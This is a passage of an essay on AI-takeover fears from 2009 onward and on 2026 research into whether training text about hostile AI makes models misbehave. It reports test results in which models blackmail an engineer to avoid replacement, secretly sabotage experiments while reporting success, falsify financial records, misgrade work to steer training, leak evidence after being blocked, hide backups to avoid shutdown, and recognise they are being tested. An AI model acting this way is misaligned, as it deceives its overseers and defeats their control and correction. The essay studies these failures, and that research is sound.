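They did not all agree. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that a singularity would definitely happen eventually and might come within a couple of decades. According to Fortnow's *The Singularity* (Computational Complexity, 2009), McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself and use its new abilities to do so again. Chatbots reached the first milestone within about fifteen years. McAllester therefore accepted the premise behind the fears, although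 Fortnow doesn't record whether he expected the result to be bad.

The panel doubted the danger but took it seriously enough to want more research. Members agreed that scientists needed better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Verifying a program means proving that it will stay within certain limits, for example that the software in a lift will never move the car while the doors are open. Some members also wanted a more exact definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely one was and what the risks would be.

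The other subgroups discussed nearer problems, including privacy, legal liability, machines that appear to care about people, and computer viruses that might learn about their victims. These problems seem to have made more of an impression on at least one member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. He told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and that the meeting made him want to speak out about the collection of personal data.

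The New York Times article ran on the front page under a headline about scientists' worries. It mentioned HAL, but only as an example of a machine that was a long way off. A photograph showed a robot plugging itself in, with the caption "Servant now, master later?" Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

Eden and his co-editors included the interim report in a 2012 book as the chapter *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with replies by Vinge and the computer scientist Itamar Arel. Vinge agreed with the panel that AI research is only part of a much larger human effort, and he thought better tools for collaboration were the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would get involved, "mostly for happy reasons". His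 short reply is much calmer than his 1993 essay and doesn't return to the problem of keeping a superhuman machine under control.

Arel was more critical. He thought the report reflected the disappointment of researchers who had waited decades for a breakthrough and had come to think of AI in narrow terms. He wanted them to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how much time people would have to control it. He warned that dismissing the possibility might be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He also saw promise in ideas from brain science, such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

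### Whether Skynet made the subject disreputable

The argument that Skynet delayed safety research is roughly that a researcher who wanted to study loss of control in 2009 would have had to convince colleagues and funders that the work had nothing to do with killer robots. Many would have chosen an easier subject, and the resulting shortage of papers would have made loss of control look even less serious.

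People who work on AI risk found the image a nuisance. Emilia Javorsky is a director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI and other technologies. In Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, she recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The interim report, which traced the fear of catastrophe to fiction, also gives some support to Eden's charge that critics attack film plots instead of arguments. But these complaints are about bad publicity and bad arguments, and none of them includes an example of a project that lost its funding, or a student who chose another subject, because of a film. The closest example is from the weapons debate, where, by Carpenter's account, disarmament groups refused to help because they feared ridicule.

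Slow progress could have discouraged safety research even without the influence of films. In 2009 computers still struggled to recognise ordinary objects in photographs. A scientist who had spent the week trying to make a robot find a cup had good reason to doubt that robots would soon take over.

Researchers also distrusted the people giving the warnings. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that members had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. He wrote that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. This explanation is hard to separate completely from the one about Skynet, since an outsider's warning may sound alarmist partly because it resembles a film.

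By the time of Selman's talk, many AI researchers had changed their minds and thought human-level AI was approaching. He said the main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For more than fifty years, researchers had written programs that could reason and plan, assuming that something else would supply a description of the program's surroundings. Selman said that even Thrun's prize-winning car had driven "blind". Once computers could recognise images and sounds, researchers could use all those older methods in the real world.

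Deep learning was largely responsible, and it had taken much of the field by surprise. Selman noted that its core ideas dated from the 1980s but needed far more data and computing power to succeed, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks by the time these were available. The surprise was also a reason to be less confident in forecasts of slow progress. He also listed large engineering teams and commercial investment on a scale the field had never seen, but not better films or a more accurate public picture of AI.

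Researchers changed their minds while editors were still using the same pictures, and the technology had changed most. In May 2015 The New York Times ran Markoff's *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015). The same year, a leading computing journal published *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) with a picture of HAL's camera eye. This suggests that embarrassment about Skynet was not the main obstacle, since we would then expect opinion to have changed after the image faded or somebody found a better one, and neither had happened.

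This doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since researchers might have become interested somewhat earlier without Skynet. Selman was giving his own account, not survey results, and other things happened during those years, such as the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The best evidence would come from people who considered working on AI risk and decided against it, preferably from letters or grant applications written at the time. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) takes a similar approach to a different question, using the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to study how literature influenced his life and work.

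### Killer robots and overpopulation on Mars

In 2014 and 2015 the most famous warnings still came from outsiders, including Stephen Hawking, who had co-written the op-ed about *Transcendence*, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the three was an AI researcher. It quoted Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy".

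Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is useful. A chess program can beat any human player and still do nothing until someone starts a game. But developers can build systems that have both, such as the OpenAI model behind "Skynet Day".

Thomas Dietterich, another former panel member, was president of AAAI by 2015. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) thought doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science, but they still wanted research on them. In a passage quoted in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, they wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control even if they thought the risk "very small and far in the future". Horvitz's position had changed little since 2009, when his panel had also expressed doubt and asked for research.

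Andrew Ng, who by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument against working on the subject. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding and pollution might then kill many of them, but he argued that nobody could do anything productive about it now.

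Ng also gave a technical reason for thinking the danger was distant. Translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different methods. The example is less convincing now, because language models translate far better than those programs did.

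Ng described the danger shown in the films. He talked about software that turns "evil" and about whether machines were on a path to consciousness, but Omohundro's argument requires neither malice nor consciousness. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, Ng said that the idea of general intelligence made people picture killer robots, whereas nearly all recent projects used AI for specialised tasks.

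Ng repeated the Mars comparison in 2016. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he didn't object to other people forming committees on killer robots but didn't want to be on one, although he had been on one seven years earlier. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he complained that hype about evil AI was helping hide the more serious problem of people losing their work to software. If he was right, the Skynet image was doing harm by frightening people about the wrong thing, but surveys from the following years found the public more aware of the threat to jobs than of a machine takeover.

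Etzioni tried to measure what experts thought. In March 2016, AAAI sent his question to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers it has honoured for major contributions. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it, MIT Technology Review (2016) reports. Eighty replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results, which work out as follows:

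- within 10 years: nobody
- in 10 to 25 years: 6 people (7.5 per cent)
- in more than 25 years: 54 people (67.5 per cent)
- never: 20 people (25 per cent)

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe, who studied AI policy, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was worried even though he had himself answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe pointed out that the same results could have produced a headline saying 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Their criticism is fair, because Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

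The survey also shows why a distant danger isn't a reason to wait. Suppose we treat the fellows' answers as odds and assume that learning to control a superintelligence would take ten years. Researchers who started in 2016 would finish in 2026, before the earliest date any fellow chose. If they waited until 2031, they would finish in 2041, with a 7.5 per cent chance that superintelligence had already arrived. Starting early makes sense only if early work is useful, which Ng doubted. But the panel he had sat on had already suggested working on better ways to verify what complex systems will do.

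In September 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Horvitz had been behind this project too, and the organisers modelled it on the AAAI panel. They plan to commission a new assessment every five years for at least a century. The first report was about daily life in a typical North American city, so its seventeen authors left out military uses.

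The overview, which AI100 also published as *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), was even firmer about films than the AAAI panel had been. It begins by saying that the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels "are fictional", and adds that a race of superhuman robots is not on the horizon and is probably not even possible. It found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Horvitz's AI100 slides (2016) put this finding under a heading about concerns with the "Rise of the Machines", which is also the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film.

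Five of the 2016 report's seventeen authors had been members of the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven people on the committee that oversaw the report. The agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believed than agreement between independent reports would be.

The 2016 report gave a better reason for its confidence than the fact that films are made up. It stated that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals of its own, or was likely to in the near future. This at least addressed the right question, because Omohundro's argument depends on machines that pursue goals. However, the claim covers only the near future and has little bearing on what would happen if someone did build such a machine.

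AI100 also warned that fear could make AI less safe. It argued that if society approached the technology mainly with "fear and suspicion", mistakes would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hold back work on safety. People who blame Skynet for delaying safety research think the image did harm by embarrassing scientists, whereas the Stanford report's concern was that fear would lead the public to make bad decisions. The report gave no example of fear having had this effect, and the surveys and experiments on films suggest that films do little to reduce support for AI.

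### Fiction that drew people in

The Singularity Institute saw films as a chance to recruit. On 15 July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened, it announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", which was to have articles, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. In the film, a central computer reasons from Asimov's Three Laws that it must protect people by taking control of them. *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) argued that many people took the laws seriously as a way to control real AI, and that this was dangerous.

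Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people". He made the announcement before anyone could tell whether the film had that effect. Three years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped found the institute, complained about people who treat films as evidence. These positions are compatible because the website used the film to get attention but made arguments that didn't depend on it.

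Some researchers say that fiction brought them into the field. *What AI researchers read* (Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard), a pilot study, reports interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. It identifies six areas in which literature played a part: choice of career, focus of research, the forming of communities, communication, ethical thinking, and ideas about future societies. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon 2022) gives examples. One interviewee wanted to become an expert in robot minds because of Asimov's stories, whose heroine, Susan Calvin, has that job. Another said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not given them their research ideas. A third, who worked on computers and emotion, said Agatha Christie had helped her understand how people behave.

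Researchers had to deal with *The Terminator* mainly when they talked to the public. Some used stories like it as examples, and others started from them to explain why real AI was different. That fits the complaints about publicity, but it doesn't show that the film changed what anyone worked on.

The study also couldn't have found people whom fiction had put off AI altogether, because it interviewed only AI researchers. Dillon worries that shared favourite books, though they can help colleagues get along, may make other people feel that they don't belong, especially if white British and American men wrote most of them. One British research centre named two common areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

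Dillon warns that many claims of fiction directly inspiring an invention are wrong or exaggerated. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a radio magazine, not in a story as is commonly believed. A better-supported case is Minsky, who spent six months trying without success to build the space elevator from one of Clarke's novels.

Fiction's influence on the design of particular machines is easier to trace. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) mentions JackIn, a Japanese system for seeing through another person's eyes that was named after a phrase in *Neuromancer*, and an optical camouflage project whose inventor credited *Ghost in the Shell*. DeFalco notes in *Reading Robots* that robot designers often cite *Star Wars*, Asimov and Pixar films as inspirations for how their machines look and behave.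 Nearly all these examples come from fiction that makes technology look useful or exciting, whereas engineers have little reason to name a product after Skynet.

In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched a large library of computing papers for eighteen well-known fictional robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, or fewer than three mentions a year. Most of the mentions were neutral or utopian, and philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical ones did. Osawa and colleagues note that technical papers occasionally cite Skynet as a negative vision of AI.

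These counts suggest that computer scientists were not preoccupied with hostile robots in their published work. They can't show whether Skynet made researchers avoid a subject, because they cover only papers that were written. They may also leave out some of fiction's influence, since a scientist who loved *Star Wars* as a child may never have had a reason to mention R2-D2 in a paper.

### Warnings in 2026

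In 2009 AI researchers could dismiss talk of a machine takeover as coming from novelists and futurists. By 2026 some of the people warning of one had helped create the technology. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

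The worry was that training rewards models for getting high scores, not for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Like Wiener's bottle factory, such a model would achieve the wrong goal. Christiano's forecast is one expert's judgement. Some researchers, such as Melanie Mitchell, doubt the argument that machines would seek power.

Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. *The Terminator* probably didn't cause his fears, since he saw the film in 1984, enjoyed it, and kept working on neural networks for almost forty years before he began warning the public about them in 2023.

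## Stories about hostile AI as training data for AI models

Experiments published in 2026 show fairly clearly that training small AI models on writing about AI can change how they behave. Nobody has shown that stories like *The Terminator* in particular cause this change, although several news outlets reported in May 2026 that science fiction had taught a chatbot to blackmail people.

### From a story to a model's behaviour

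A story could affect a model in this way:

1. Much of the text about AI that the model learns to predict in pretraining describes machines that lie, resist shutdown or kill people, so the model comes to expect such behaviour from an AI.
2. Developers tell the model that it is an AI, often in the first line of its instructions.
3. Further training teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In situations that this training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in general.

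Suppose a model has been trained on thousands of polite conversations about recipes and tax returns, but never on a task in which it controls an email account. A company then gives it control of an account, and an email arrives saying that an engineer will shut the model down at five o'clock. In its training text, scenes that begin this way may often continue with the machine fighting back.

A model can apply a description to itself even if the description isn't a story. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

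Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, introduced the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). "Misalignment" means that a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and the idea is that training a model on predictions of such behaviour might help cause it. Turner wanted researchers to test this, and still called it "pretty hypothetical" in an interview with Transformer. He had noticed that much of the bad behaviour in recent models resembled what bloggers and researchers had predicted years earlier. The predictions might have helped cause the behaviour, but they might also just have been correct, or researchers might be finding only what they look for. If the predictions were correct, the most likely reason is instrumental convergence, because staying switched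 on is useful for almost any goal, whatever a model has read.

Turner cited an early analysis that estimated which training passages had contributed most to a model's answer that it would prefer to remain functional. The top passage was a script about HAL 9000. Replying to Turner's post, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second was about a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake, which suggests that a model could also learn about self-preservation from stories without machines.

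In a 2025 case that is easier to trace, an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 model family sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of the company's safety experiments, whose transcripts had been published. It mentioned Jones Foods, the chicken company in the experiment's fictional scenario. The model could hardly have learned that detail anywhere but from the experiment, which was safety research rather than a film or novel.

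### Training models with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Turner's idea on models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model's training sets. These are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The four main models differed only in their text:

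- ordinary web text;
- the same text with most discussion of AI removed;
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly;
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave well.

The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the text. Other AI models wrote them in many forms, including news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

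The filter removed much more than stories about killer robots, because the researchers wanted to miss as little as possible and accepted that they would lose a lot of harmless text. It removed any document that mentioned Skynet, HAL 9000, OpenAI, "large language models" or "transformer", the name of the design behind most such models. The word "transformer" may also have caught some articles about electricity substations. The filter also removed documents that combined a term such as "robot" with a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The removed documents included a news report of a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Altogether the filter took out 9.3 per cent of the main training text, and the researchers made up the difference by repeating documents that remained.

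The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, which an AI model had written from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offered something useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

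The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. It includes two extra models that trained on invented documents only at the end of pretraining. The last column gives results after every model had the same further training in conversation and safety.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Held-out situations | Situations like those in the documents, after further training |
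|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent, and from 40 to 22 per cent on the held-out questions, as Turner's idea predicts. But the filter removed news, safety research and technical articles as well as fiction, so the result can't show how much of the difference came from stories.

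Some of the gap may also come from the way small models handle multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, which may have pushed its score up towards 50. However, the filtered model scored worse than the ordinary model on traits such as psychopathy in a personality test, probably because it had learned so little about what an AI is that its answers were closer to guesses.

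Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate only from 45 to 51 per cent, and made no difference on the held-out questions. Adding them at the end raised the rate to 74 per cent, and to 68 per cent on the held-out questions. Both figures are well above chance, and they are the study's clearest evidence that text about badly behaved AIs can make a model worse. However, half of all the text in that last stage described AIs behaving badly, a far higher share than on the ordinary web.

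### What survived further training

After further training, the advantage of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. The models trained on good examples still did much better than the others. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples throughout finished at 27 per cent, below the 35 per cent of the model trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen many examples of bad behaviour early in training may be easier to correct later, as other researchers have found with toxic language, though they don't claim to fully understand the effect. The result matters because commercial models also encounter stories about hostile AI throughout pretraining, rather than all at the end. If the same effect occurred in a commercial model, more of these stories would not make the finished product worse. However, the evidence comes from only one training run, and the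 researchers couldn't afford to repeat any of the runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

If the second step of the explanation is right, a model trained on ordinary text should behave worse when it is told that it is an AI. The published results are mixed. After further training, the ordinary model's rate rose from 35 to 41 per cent when it was given the instruction "You are an AI assistant", while the filtered model's stayed at 31. But the rates for three models from other developers fell, including that of Meta's Llama 2, which went from 44 to 30 per cent. Perhaps their developers had trained them more thoroughly in how an AI assistant should behave, in which case the expectation from pretraining would matter less.

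The questions also measure which of two answers a model picks, not what it would do with an email account and several hours to work. The 6.9-billion-parameter models weren't capable enough to test that realistically. When the researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, all of them, including those that had trained on the good examples, began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One that had trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

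### Anthropic's blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4 a simulated job at a company, with emails showing that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail (Fortune, 2025). In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair.

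Anthropic later ran similar tests on models from other developers. According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, blackmail rates ranged from 79 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 96 per cent for Claude. When the testers removed every threat to the model, no model blackmailed anyone. That result fits more than one explanation, because a threat of shutdown gives any system with a goal a reason to act and also makes a set of office emails resemble the opening of a thriller.

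In May 2026 Anthropic published its account of the cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three hypotheses:

1. Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded this kind of action.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training in skills.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

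They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. When the researchers repeated parts of the later training on a smaller model, its behaviour improved slightly, which suggested that the later training wasn't causing the problem. This is fair evidence against the first hypothesis but weaker evidence against the second, because the training they repeated was mainly about avoiding harm. The experiment would not have shown whether, say, learning to write software had bad side effects.

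One of their experiments varied only the name of the AI in a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a random name. The researchers inferred that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character of Claude, and that under another name the model's behaviour depended more on what it had learned about AI in general. The model still sabotaged the research quite often under the name Claude, so the name was only part of the explanation.

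They also tried to change those expectations with fiction. An AI model wrote stories about AIs that follow Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about the length of a hundred novels, significantly reduced bad behaviour in the tests.

A later set of about 12,000 stories described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions and showed it coping calmly with criticism and difficult conversations. After training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered, and they think any collection showing AI as kind and ethical might have worked.

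Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They added helpful AI characters to old novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories helped far less than short documents about what an AI should do in a dangerous situation. One reason may be that most of the text in a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. Small models may also be unable to apply the example of Huck's companion to a question about designing a successor. Anthropic was training larger models, and its stories spelled out the reasons behind the AI's decisions.

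### What Anthropic tested and what the headlines claimed

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. They did not test this, which would have required pretraining a model without the science fiction and seeing whether it still attempted blackmail. Their experiments show that expectations from pretraining affect behaviour and that further training on good stories can improve it, but they do not show that the expectations came from science fiction.

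Other treatments also reduced misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4's initial misconduct rate was 22 per cent, averaged across three tests that included the blackmail one. Training it on examples in which an AI simply declined to misbehave reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives good advice. Those conversations weren't stories about AI, and their success doesn't show that the model had originally learned blackmail from examples of bad advice.

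Anthropic was more definite on the social network X than in the technical report, saying it believed that the blackmail originally came from online writing about evil AIs that want to survive. Online writing includes news, blog posts and safety research, but the press mostly wrote about fiction. In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) reported for Euronews that the company thought fictional stories online were the reason. Ars Technica published *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) a few days later. The Next Web (2026) made the strongest claim, writing that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

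Silicon Canals was more careful, noting that the study had not isolated science fiction as the cause. Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large for its own model's behaviour. The criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic chose the training text. But the company had also admitted that its later training at the time "wasn't making it better", and the technical report attributes much of the behaviour to gaps in that training, which headlines about evil robots did not mention.

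Anthropic's public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, with no blackmail. According to a footnote, Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, with a rate below 1 per cent, and later models may have seen descriptions of the test during pretraining. A model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason alone. In a separate experiment, researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

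### Failures in other scenarios

By the summer of 2026, blackmail was no longer the most revealing test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put newer models from six developers into simulated jobs and looked for other kinds of misconduct. They found four:

- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it believed would stop an AI from being able to withdraw its consent. It secretly replaced a data file with zeros, then reported that the experiment had succeeded. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs.
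- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. It falsified records in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.
- Several Claude models gave false grades to other models' work. The work showed an AI refusing to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs, and a truthful grade would have trained future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 86 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent when the researchers reversed the consequence.
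- Claude Opus 4.5, in the role of an assistant at Anthropic, found evidence that the company was exaggerating a safety result. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, it gave the evidence to a nervous employee and helped her to write a post that would raise the matter with other laboratories.

Very little of this behaviour resembles Skynet's. In the fraud case, the model was too obedient. In the other three, it deceived or disobeyed people for what it treated as moral reasons, which is closer to a whistleblower story than to one about a robot war. If the models were imitating anything, they could have been drawing on more than stories about hostile machines, but Lynch and colleagues didn't test where the behaviour came from.

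Another scenario was more like the films. A simulated agent running on Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, the agent copied its memory files to a public website. After being told to remove the copy, it took down the visible notice but made a secret backup. Its written reasoning included the line "I can't risk being deleted".

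The figures don't show how common such behaviour is in real use, or which developer's models are safest, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models until they found some. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, so it may have been responding to the artificial set-up. But the results show that a perfect score on the blackmail test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

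### Whether writers should change how they discuss AI

Hardly anyone who has studied whether stories about hostile AI make models worse recommends that people stop writing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control, asked Turner to make clear that people should still discuss the danger openly. He feared that others would use the idea that such stories make models worse as an easy way to dismiss anyone who worried about AI. Turner added a notice advising readers to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He also doubted that self-censorship could remove enough text to make a difference.

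The numbers support him, since a novel of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens, or one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used for the main stage of pretraining. A famous film takes up far more space in training text than its script alone, because reviewers, fans and journalists keep retelling the plot, and so nobody could withdraw it now. But developers choose the training text and can change it without asking anyone to stop writing.

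AI developers' best option seems to be to add good examples of AI behaviour to the training data and leave the bad ones in. In the small models, adding good examples to ordinary text reduced bad choices to 9 per cent, and filtering the text as well reduced them only slightly further, to 4 per cent. That small advantage largely disappeared after further training. Average scores on tests of general ability fell slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Half a billion tokens of good examples added late in training worked nearly as well as five billion spread throughout.

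Writing good examples also requires people to have thought about what could go wrong. Many of the documents that worked best describe an AI that considers deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown, and explain why it decides against it. A model that had never encountered the danger couldn't learn that lesson. A commenter on Turner's post similarly argued that people may want AI systems to help make more powerful systems safe, and that a system ignorant of how AI can fail would be of little use for that.

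Some people are already writing with AI models in mind as readers. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who thought that *AI 2027* might help to bring about the disaster it describes. It suggests that if stories about hostile AI can make models worse, a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people should make them better. One group received a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for such fiction. On present evidence, these stories would help most if developers deliberately trained models on large numbers of them, and less if they were simply posted around the internet.

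The case for caution is better for technical details than for stories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude Sonnet 4 recognised certain tests as tests less than 10 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time. Redwood thought the newer model had probably trained on similar tests. Alek Westover, who works there, favours filtering training data to remove descriptions of the security measures that developers use to catch misbehaving models. He thinks a model that had to work out for itself how to get round these measures would be more likely to make a mistake that people could spot. Such filtering would affect research papers and blog posts far more than novels or films.
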